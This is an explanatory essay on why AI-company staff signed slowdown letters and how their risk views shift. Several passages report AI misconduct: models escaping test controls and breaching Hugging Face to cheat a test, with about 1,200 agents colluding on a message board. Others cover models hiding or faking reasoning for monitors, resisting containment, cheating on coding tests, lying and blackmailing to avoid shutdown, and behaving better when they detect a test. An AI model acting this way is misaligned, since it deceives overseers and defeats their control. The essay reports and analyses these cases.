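*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by Wang (2026), traces the leaders and funders of the two nonprofits that organised the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, to the effective altruism movement. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and later worked for a grant-maker with ties to it. These connections matter for the selection of signers because organisers tend to start with people they know, so employees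 in the same social circle were probably more likely to be asked early and by a friend. The connections are not evidence that the signers were insincere.

### Why a public list can change what people say

In his comment, Schulman also gave a reason for signing that has little to do with persuading Washington. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". For something to be common knowledge, everyone must know it, know that the others know it, and know that the others know that they know. Without it, a hundred engineers might each privately favour a slowdown while assuming that the other 99 would find the idea ridiculous.

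The economist Timur Kuran calls the resulting behaviour preference falsification, which means that people misstate what they want because of the social pressure they expect. It is one way an employee's stated view can differ from their actual view. Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that preference falsification can keep an unpopular arrangement in place for years and then let it collapse suddenly, because people decide whether to speak by watching how many others already have.

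Suppose ten engineers in a meeting all think a project should slow down. The first will say so regardless. The second will speak if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, then the second, and eventually all ten object. If the second engineer were slightly more timid and needed two people to go first, only the first would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. A manager would then hear one objection instead of ten, even though the engineers' opinions of the project were the same.

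A published list gets around this by revealing the views of hundreds of people at once. An Anthropic employee who would have needed 50 colleagues to go first could now see several hundred. Anonymous signatures contribute less because they don't show employees which of their colleagues agree. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for the same effect between companies and countries. He wrote that coordination would become possible once everyone could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

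The list could also discourage sceptics from speaking up, since preference falsification can hide scepticism as easily as fear. An Anthropic engineer who thinks the worry is overblown now knows that 533 colleagues and the chief executive have taken the other side. If she keeps quiet, the company will look more united than it is.

There is little evidence yet that the list set off a cascade. About 86% of the signatures it had by 2 August were there on the first evening. However, the organisers had circulated the text before publication, so people may have been persuading each other in private. The list's main effect may also be on what staff say in meetings rather than on how many sign. Any confidence the list gave people at OpenAI may not have lasted. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had signed by name, and after the company dismissed them in October, they wrote that former colleagues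 had become afraid to speak. They don't connect their dismissal with the petition.

### Letters with other demands

The most successful employee letter in the industry was about OpenAI's leadership, not directly about catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees demanded that the directors bring him back and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. Signing carried little risk because of that offer, and refusing may have been harder when more than nine in ten colleagues had signed. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted for the removal as a board member.

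*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was very different. It had 13 signers, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of them were anonymous. They wrote openly of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", which the organisers of the 2026 letter avoided. As AI for Less Suffering summarises them, they had four demands:

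- Companies should not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risk.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns.
- Companies should let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

Former OpenAI employees had particular reason to worry about speaking out, because the company's exit agreements had put their shares at risk if they criticised it. OpenAI began releasing people from those terms in May, before the letter came out in June, so the letter didn't cause that change. Platformer complained that the signers called their company reckless but offered few details. The lack of detail is understandable, since the signers were partly protesting against confidentiality, but it left readers with little to check.

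In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Their signatures are therefore stronger evidence of concern than signatures on a statement that management endorses. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

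More employees signed a letter about military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees responded with "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their own leaders to keep the same limits. It had more than 200 signers in the first report, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand. The organisers verified signers' identities but let them stay anonymous, and about half of the first 450 gave their names.

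Like Schulman, these signers understood why common knowledge matters. They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, but "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Despite these letters, OpenAI and Google both signed contracts with the Pentagon.

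Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. The company gave up the contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that current and former employees blame layoffs and cost-cutting for their weaker position since then. Being hard to replace also helps explain why OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023, when nearly all of them were threatening to leave at once and a rival was ready to hire them. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made no threat, and they addressed their request to a government rather than their employers.

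At Google, the military letter drew at least twice as many signatures as *Pacing the Frontier* did. At OpenAI, the military letter had about 50 or 60 early signers, while the later *Pacing the Frontier* had 330. Google's workforce has a tradition of protest over weapons, and OpenAI's management had endorsed the idea of pacing, so the counts are not good evidence of whether each company's staff fear military AI or loss of control more. Some people care about both. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name in July and resigned in October over Google's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

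## How do employees come to hold their views?

Most of Anthropic's early recruits feared AI before they applied, and the company's interviewers favoured people who shared its mission. After joining, they regularly heard the chief executive set out his view of the future. Both hiring and company culture probably shape what employees think about risk, but the evidence for hiring is better. Outsiders know much less about hiring or culture at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

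### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that "the people make the place", meaning that a workplace's character depends mainly on who works there and less on its structure. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a teaching guide, describes the three steps of his model. People apply to organisations that seem to match their personality and values (attraction). The organisation hires those who resemble its existing staff (selection). People who fit badly leave (attrition). Those who remain are more alike, and they attract and choose the next recruits, so the founders' outlook can persist long after the founders stop doing the hiring.

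The evidence for the model is mixed. A 1998 study by Schneider and colleagues found that managers within an organisation had similar personalities, but AURA Lab says such effects are often modest. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested only attraction. They showed university students job interviews with two fictional employers, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded group effort, and had each student choose one of two job offers. Of the 14 psychological needs they measured, only the need for achievement differed between students who chose one employer and those who chose the other.

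Those employers differed only in how they rewarded people. A company whose founders say its technology could destroy humanity is far more distinctive, so it probably attracts a more unusual set of applicants. The studies also measured personality, so applying the model to opinions about AI extends it beyond what they tested.

Anthropic's early years fit the model well. The company had a safety team before it had a product, so an applicant in 2021 had little reason to join except interest in the research and the mission. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces much of a Washington Post report from that November, based on interviews with more than a dozen people. Former employees told the Post that even candidates for back-office jobs had to pass a "culture interview". A hiring manager told one unsuccessful candidate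 it was partly an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in late 2022, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on saying yes.

People who apply today have other reasons to want the job. Some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked in the culture interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. Two former employees said this question was new, and posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest interviewers were using it by 2025.

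Even an interview that favors candidates worried about extinction can't do much to offset a change in the pool of applicants. Suppose 80% of applicants in 2021 were worried, compared with 20% now, and that the interview passes 60% of worried candidates and 30% of the rest. About 89% of the people hired in 2021 would be worried, but only 33% of those hired now. If coaching taught unworried candidates to pass as often as worried ones, the worried share of new hires would fall to 20%.

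Anthropic has also grown so quickly that any company-wide average mostly reflects recent hires. In *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, the workforce-data company Revelio Labs estimates that headcount rose from 617 in 2023 to 4,747 in June 2026. Even if all 617 had stayed, they would be only 13% of the total. If 89% of them were worried and 33% of everyone else, the company-wide share would have fallen from 89% to about 41% without anyone changing their mind. Even if all the early employees were worried, the current share would be only 42%.

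Attrition could now push opinion in either direction. An engineer who just wants to build interesting things fits badly among worried researchers, but if most of the staff came for the product or the pay, a researcher who wants to slow down may be the one who doesn't fit. Outsiders can't tell which kind of employee is leaving faster without knowing what the leavers believed.

### What employees hear inside Anthropic

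Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes essays and long memos for his staff and speaks to them twice a month, in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". He spends about 40% of his time on culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). The Washington Post found that people at the company treat several beliefs in this material as obvious: AI that surpasses humans is inevitable, the United States must limit China's AI development, and Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious.

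In a 2022 memo to staff, which became public through court records, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20% to 30%. He also thought truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A new employee in 2022 therefore started work knowing that the boss saw this much danger in the company's own field.

Outsiders have seen little of what Amodei writes for staff. In March 2026 the technology journalist Alex Heath (2026) could find only two leaked memos. Descriptions of Anthropic's culture mostly come from people who chose to talk to reporters. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo calls the company's staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer, and reports that some researchers find the company "cultish".

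It is hard to say how much the talks and memos change anyone's mind, because most of the audience had already passed an interview about the mission. Many early employees had also heard the arguments before Amodei made them at work, since effective altruists had debated AI risk for years. Company culture probably reinforced a fear these employees already had.

Vendrov's memoir is a rare account of a person's views changing under this kind of influence. About forty people worked in the office when he arrived. At lunch one day, someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

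Vendrov soon came to doubt Anthropic's plan. He didn't see how its alignment research would work on much more capable systems, and he found the commercial work dull. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he kept losing the arguments. "I swallow my doubts", he writes of that November. By December he had decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

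Vendrov stopped trusting his own judgement because the people around him argued better than he did, though nobody silenced him. His doubts were about the company's strategy, so this made him less critical of his employer rather than more afraid of AI. A strong culture could have both effects at once. He warns that he wrote from memory, years later, about a few months in a junior job, and that emotional moments are easier to remember.

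If many employees take their opinions from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The effective number of independent opinions is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 employees count as about five independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation at Anthropic, but even a modest one would make a thousand worried employees much weaker evidence of danger than a thousand people who had become worried independently.

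### How other companies compare

Jacob Coxon spent three years in model-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

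Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Benton can vouch for what Coxon wrote about Anthropic, but he is a less useful witness to opinion at OpenAI. Coxon's judgement of OpenAI is also hard to check. If a colleague there had thought carefully about extinction and decided it was unlikely, Coxon might have assumed that the colleague hadn't grasped the stakes.

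Selection could explain much of the contrast he saw. When Amodei's group left OpenAI, they took some of its most worried people with them and then recruited more. Those departures made OpenAI's remaining staff less worried on average and gave Anthropic a core of worried employees, whether or not either company's culture had any effect.

Some of the most prominent people at Meta have been dismissive of AI risk. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research for many years before leaving, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to an October 2026 headline in Fortune. Mark Zuckerberg has complained about rivals' talk of doom. New employees at Meta have probably heard a very different message than new employees at Anthropic. But Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so its senior people don't all agree.

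Shane Legg's signature on the same letter is evidence that at least one Google DeepMind founder takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what new recruits hear from their managers. We can infer even less about xAI, which is absent from the list. Reporters have covered Anthropic's culture far more than any other lab's, but staff elsewhere may form their views differently.

### The argument for staying in the race

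Many employees who fear the technology keep building it. Samuel Marks gave two reasons: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The fear of competitors supports an argument with four premises:

- Someone will soon build extremely powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
- The danger depends partly on which company leads.
- The careful company would handle the technology better than the rivals that would otherwise lead.
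- By taking part, it removes more danger through its care than it adds by speeding up the competition.

An individual employee also has to believe that they make the company more careful than a replacement would.

The premises fit together in a simple calculation. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if a careless company leads, r the chance if the careful one leads, and p the careful company's chance of leading if it takes part. Let a be the extra risk from a faster race. Taking part reduces the total risk only if p(R − r) is greater than a.

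If R is 30%, r is 20% and p is one in four, the careful company's participation removes 2.5 percentage points of risk. If the extra competition adds three points of risk, the company has made the world more dangerous despite being more careful than its rivals. An employee who is sure of the company's good intentions still needs to judge how much the company speeds everyone else up.

The result depends on the gap between R and r, not on how high they are. With R at 70% and r at 60%, the benefit is still 2.5 points. Someone can therefore believe that the work may kill everyone and carry on doing it without contradicting themselves. But the argument includes no level of risk at which to stop, so people who rely on it could keep going as the danger rises, provided they expect their rivals to be worse.

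Critics object that every competitor can reason the same way. People who distrusted the leading developer have twice responded by starting another one. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. Five years later, Amodei's group left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and fear of Altman became a rallying cry for the early team, according to 赵's Chinese-language profile of Amodei, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*.

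Employees at every AI lab could sincerely think theirs is the most careful, though they can't all be right. A former employee told the Washington Post that Anthropic's staff saw themselves as "the responsible ones" and so thought it was responsible for them to acquire more power. Some outsiders disagree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

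Defenders can reply that some companies really are more careful, even if many others believe they are too. The best evidence would be decisions that cost a company money. Anthropic has refused the Pentagon's terms and has limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But Axios points out that it is unclear whether either decision cost the company money overall, since Claude topped the American app charts after the Pentagon dispute.

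Anthropic defends itself by saying it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. For this to work, rivals would have to adopt better practices because of Anthropic and keep to them when they fall behind. Anthropic would then reduce the danger from its rivals as well as from itself, which would make taking part more worthwhile than the calculation above suggests.

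Another reply is to accept the objection and conclude that only a binding agreement can get the companies out of their prisoner's dilemma. At the stock-market launch, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. Without an agreement, that promise conflicts with the case for staying in the race, because a long enough delay would let the rivals he fears take the lead. The case for staying in is much more convincing from people who are also working for a binding slowdown than from people who oppose one.

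### Does learning the arguments make people worried?

The argument for staying appeals only to people who already take the danger seriously. Some of them may do so because they have read about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts who know more about safety research are more concerned.

A survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, drew 111 participants. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom were reached through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the work. These percentages match a total of 86 people rather than 111, which suggests that only about 14 respondents came from industry and eight from safety research. The survey therefore can't describe opinion at the frontier companies.

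In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presenting them with arguments that AI could cause human extinction and asking what they thought. Field used Claude to extract the objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the main ones into nine statements for his respondents to rate.

He found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

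The clusters are less separate than they sound. Correlations like Field's could also appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to worried. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the field's basic terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew safety terms were less dismissive. For example, 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41%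 of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern could be the cause of their familiarity. People who join a safety fellowship might also pick up the vocabulary and the fear from friends there, without being persuaded by the technical arguments. Experts can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, fewer than half as many knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well.

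The overall relationship is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The few safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation, because they were much less likely than other respondents to think the risks are overstated. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity, the correlation would be nearly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

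To test cause more directly, Field randomly assigned survey respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a much weaker influence than months of arguing with worried colleagues or testing an unreleased model.

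## What events and evidence have changed employees' minds?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google wrote that AI was improving faster than they had expected, and one of them said it scared him. Surprise at the pace of progress is the best-documented reason for growing concern among staff. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test environment that month, which alarmed people but probably changed their long-term expectations less. The previous winter, though, some safety researchers had become more hopeful because new models were behaving better. Nobody asked the same employees about the danger before and after any of these events, so the number who changed their minds is unknown.

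### Four explanations for a change

When a company's staff start to sound more worried, there are four possible reasons:

- Employees have seen new evidence, such as a failed safety test. Those closest to the evidence should change their minds first.
- Their colleagues have become worried, and they trust their colleagues. Even people who have seen nothing new would then change.
- Different people work there, which is selection.
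- They feel freer to say what they already thought. Public statements change, but a truly anonymous survey would find the same opinions as before.

A single event can change some people's minds and lead others to voice fears they already had. For example, a failed test might frighten ten researchers, who persuade twenty colleagues. Another fifty people might then admit to a fear they have had for years. Eighty people would sound newly worried, but only thirty would have changed their minds, and only ten because of the test itself.

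### Surprise at the pace of progress

Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said he was scared. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that things were going "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago". Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what models can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Alex Cloud of Anthropic said that a year earlier he wrote his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but that he now writes none and Claude runs his experiments.

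These people describe changes in their own expectations or work, which staff turnover can't explain. They saw the evidence firsthand, but their accounts rely on memory, and people often misremember what they used to predict.

Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with ten years in the field, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months no matter how often she updated her predictions. That pattern suggests her forecasts were too cautious. If a forecaster's median predictions are sound, progress should exceed them about half the time, and the chance that it exceeds five in a row is 1 in 32. The surprises aren't fully independent, and people remember them better than the forecasts that came true. Even so, someone with Chan's record should probably expect faster progress than their latest forecast suggests, and so should outsiders who rely on such forecasts.

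Fast progress is more frightening to people who doubt that safety work can keep up. In his comment, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, said he expected new models every couple of weeks to raise the stakes and feared that efforts to reduce the risks would fall behind.

Dario Amodei gives a similar reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. His 2022 memo shows that he was alarmed long before then, but in 2026 he changed his opinion about what to do. A survey that asked him only for a probability could have missed that change.

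### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while the company was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of a loss of control, although the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic also announced that its models had broken out of tests and reached real computer systems, and the two companies' announcements came about a week apart, according to PBS.

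Sam Altman called the breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Semafor. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the pause is better evidence of real concern than Altman's words, because delays in training are expensive, though he allows that OpenAI might have needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

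Alexander also found the reaction baffling. Researchers had predicted for years that AI systems would do this sort of thing, and Altman knew their arguments. Alexander thought anyone who had taken those arguments seriously should have expected an incident like this.

A calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. She believes a breach like this was 90% likely to have happened by now if people will lose control, and 50% likely if they won't. After the breach, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 31%. If she had thought a breach was 80% likely even if people will keep control, she should raise her estimate only to 22%.

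Some people may have reacted more strongly because the event was vivid, even if it told them little that was new. People can accept an argument for years and act on it only after seeing an example. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately aimed for vividness in an experiment where models resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who said the aim was to show policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Altman also used the word "visceral" about the breach.

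The details could also have surprised people who expected models to misbehave. Platformer reports that alarm returned in late August, when three outside investigators published a 91-page report on the breach. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 AI agents had used a shared message board to cooperate on cheating, and around 700 had joined the attack. A team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity in late May, but the company didn't grasp its importance until July. An engineer who had always assumed that a model would try to escape could still be shocked that her company took weeks to understand what was going on, though she would have learned something about OpenAI rather than about AI.

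The breach was probably not the main reason most signers backed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part. Only one of the 70 signers who commented mentioned it. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Far more gave the speed of progress as their main reason. OpenAI's staff may have avoided discussing an incident that embarrassed their employer, and the statement was about automated research, which probably influenced what signers wrote about. Even so, more of them would surely have mentioned the breach if it had been most signers' main reason.

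The call for a slowdown had also begun before July. On 4 June, Axios notes, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

In an early September interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said his caution rested more on rapid progress and models becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" than on any one incident. Forkast, however, presented the breach as the catalyst for his new willingness to slow down. Altman had an obvious motive to play down the breach, since OpenAI was under scrutiny over it, but his explanation fits what the signers wrote. He could also have been shaken by the breach in July and have had broader reasons for caution by September.

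### Private fears made public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement at a frontier company since 2023, by Fortune's count. Unlike in the earlier cases, colleagues who still worked there backed him in public. This could mean that more of them had become afraid, or that more felt able to admit it.

Coxon's account supports the second explanation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If he is right, their public statements could become much more alarming without their beliefs changing.

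Evan Hubinger, who backed him, already knew about the problem. In late 2025 he adapted an internal Anthropic document for the public as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). In September 2026 he wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The second statement reached a much larger audience, but it was consistent with the first.

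Alexander thought *Pacing the Frontier* had made this kind of openness easier by showing everyone at these companies that supporting a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". Coxon and Hubinger had both signed it.

Some evidence also suggests that fear itself has increased. Axios' reporters said that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" over months of conversations. Because these conversations were private, the change is less likely to be explained by employees having permission to speak in public. But the reporters' contacts may have changed over those months, and frightened employees have more reason to talk to a journalist.

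### The unreleased models of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article's "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" said the models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers also told Axios that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

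Two dozen sources are many for a story of this kind (Nolan's account of discontent at DeepMind relied on four). The story is therefore good evidence that staff at both companies are having this argument and that some hold the view Mills describes.

The article can't establish how many employees "many" refers to. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least 9,800 employees between them, so even if every source worked at one of the two, thirty people would be about 0.3% of the total. Some sources on the debate came from outside the companies. "Many" therefore depends on the sources' impressions of their colleagues. It could mean several thousand people or a hundred members of the safety teams, and two dozen sources could all be describing the same hundred. It might also mean most of the people who have used these models, who may be few. The article doesn't support reading "many" as "most employees".

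Someone can believe a model is unsafe to release without expecting human extinction. An engineer might object to a release only because they fear misuse, such as criminals using the model for hacking. The headline's claim that the models are "too powerful to ever release" is stronger than the article's first sentence, since someone who thinks a model is unsafe today may expect it to be ready in six months.

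The people Mills describes disagree about the remedy. Some think researchers can find a way to control the models, and others think companies should stop training new ones. The article gives no numbers for either group. A middle position is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built on them.

Holding back a model's release would address misuse by customers much better than misalignment, because a model that escapes during testing does so before its release. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their replies, neither company disputed that staff are worried.

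New evidence is the most likely explanation for this episode. Employees had access to new models whose abilities had shocked researchers. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Hiring probably had the opposite effect, since Anthropic's recent recruits were likely to be less worried than its early ones. Colleagues may well have influenced each other, because the sources described debates among people who work closely together.

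Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant business executives. Or the employees may have taken an executive's decision to press on as proof that the executive wasn't afraid. That would be a mistake, because someone who accepts the argument for staying in the race can be afraid and still press on.

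Six days after the article, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training a model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was at least six weeks, and in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The article can't have prompted the delay either, because Anthropic had already told Mills about a delay. Staff pressure may have contributed, but there is no public evidence of that.

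### Altered promises

A company can also worry its staff by going back on a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

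OpenAI later said that it was keeping the promise, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. Staff had good reason to understand it differently, since OpenAI had made the promise while announcing the team. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the promised computing power would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

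A broken promise can change an employee's view of the company without changing their view of the technology. In the earlier example about staying in the race, taking part reduced the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, given a 20% chance if the careful company led and a 30% chance if a rival did. If an engineer decides after a broken promise that the chance would be 28% with her company in the lead, the benefit falls to half a point, which even a small amount of extra competition would cancel out. She then has a strong reason to leave.

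Anthropic's policy change is harder to connect to anyone's opinion. In 2023 the company committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. None of the 70 comments on *Pacing the Frontier* mentions this, though Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that AI's risks were too serious to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone". Some employees may have taken the change as proof that competition had outweighed its commitment to pause, while others may have found it more honest than keeping a promise the company would never have honored.

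The November delay showed that Anthropic would still slow down by choice. But employees who had relied on the old commitment now had to trust management to make that choice each time. A survey could measure that trust by asking staff how likely they think the company is to delay a profitable model on its safety team's advice.

### Researchers who became less worried

Leike moved to Anthropic, and his concern about the technical problem later fell. He describes the change in his January essay *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Developers had increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. In early 2025, models trained this way were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

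Leike changed his mind because of test results, and wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. The results came from what Anthropic calls automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a separate model grades what happens. The Claude models released in September and November 2025 did much better than those from May. Fairly simple changes to the training data had cut one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail, to "essentially 0". OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

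Leike's is an unusually clear case of new evidence changing someone's mind, because he recorded his earlier fear at the time and named the results that reduced it. Those results are imperfect evidence because his colleagues designed both the training and the test, and a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Leike thinks this second problem had only a minor effect on the Claude results. He also lists what would still worry him. Researchers can check today's models because they understand what the models are doing, but nobody knows how to supervise systems too advanced for people to follow.

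Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in March that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes (*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak, 2026). Hubinger similarly thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but called the larger problem unsolved.

All three signed *Pacing the Frontier* a few months later. That doesn't mean they had changed their minds again. Leike had warned in January that automated research might leave little time to align much more capable systems, so he could be pleased with existing models and still want to slow down. If someone with both views were asked whether they are "more or less worried than last year", the answer would be hard to interpret.

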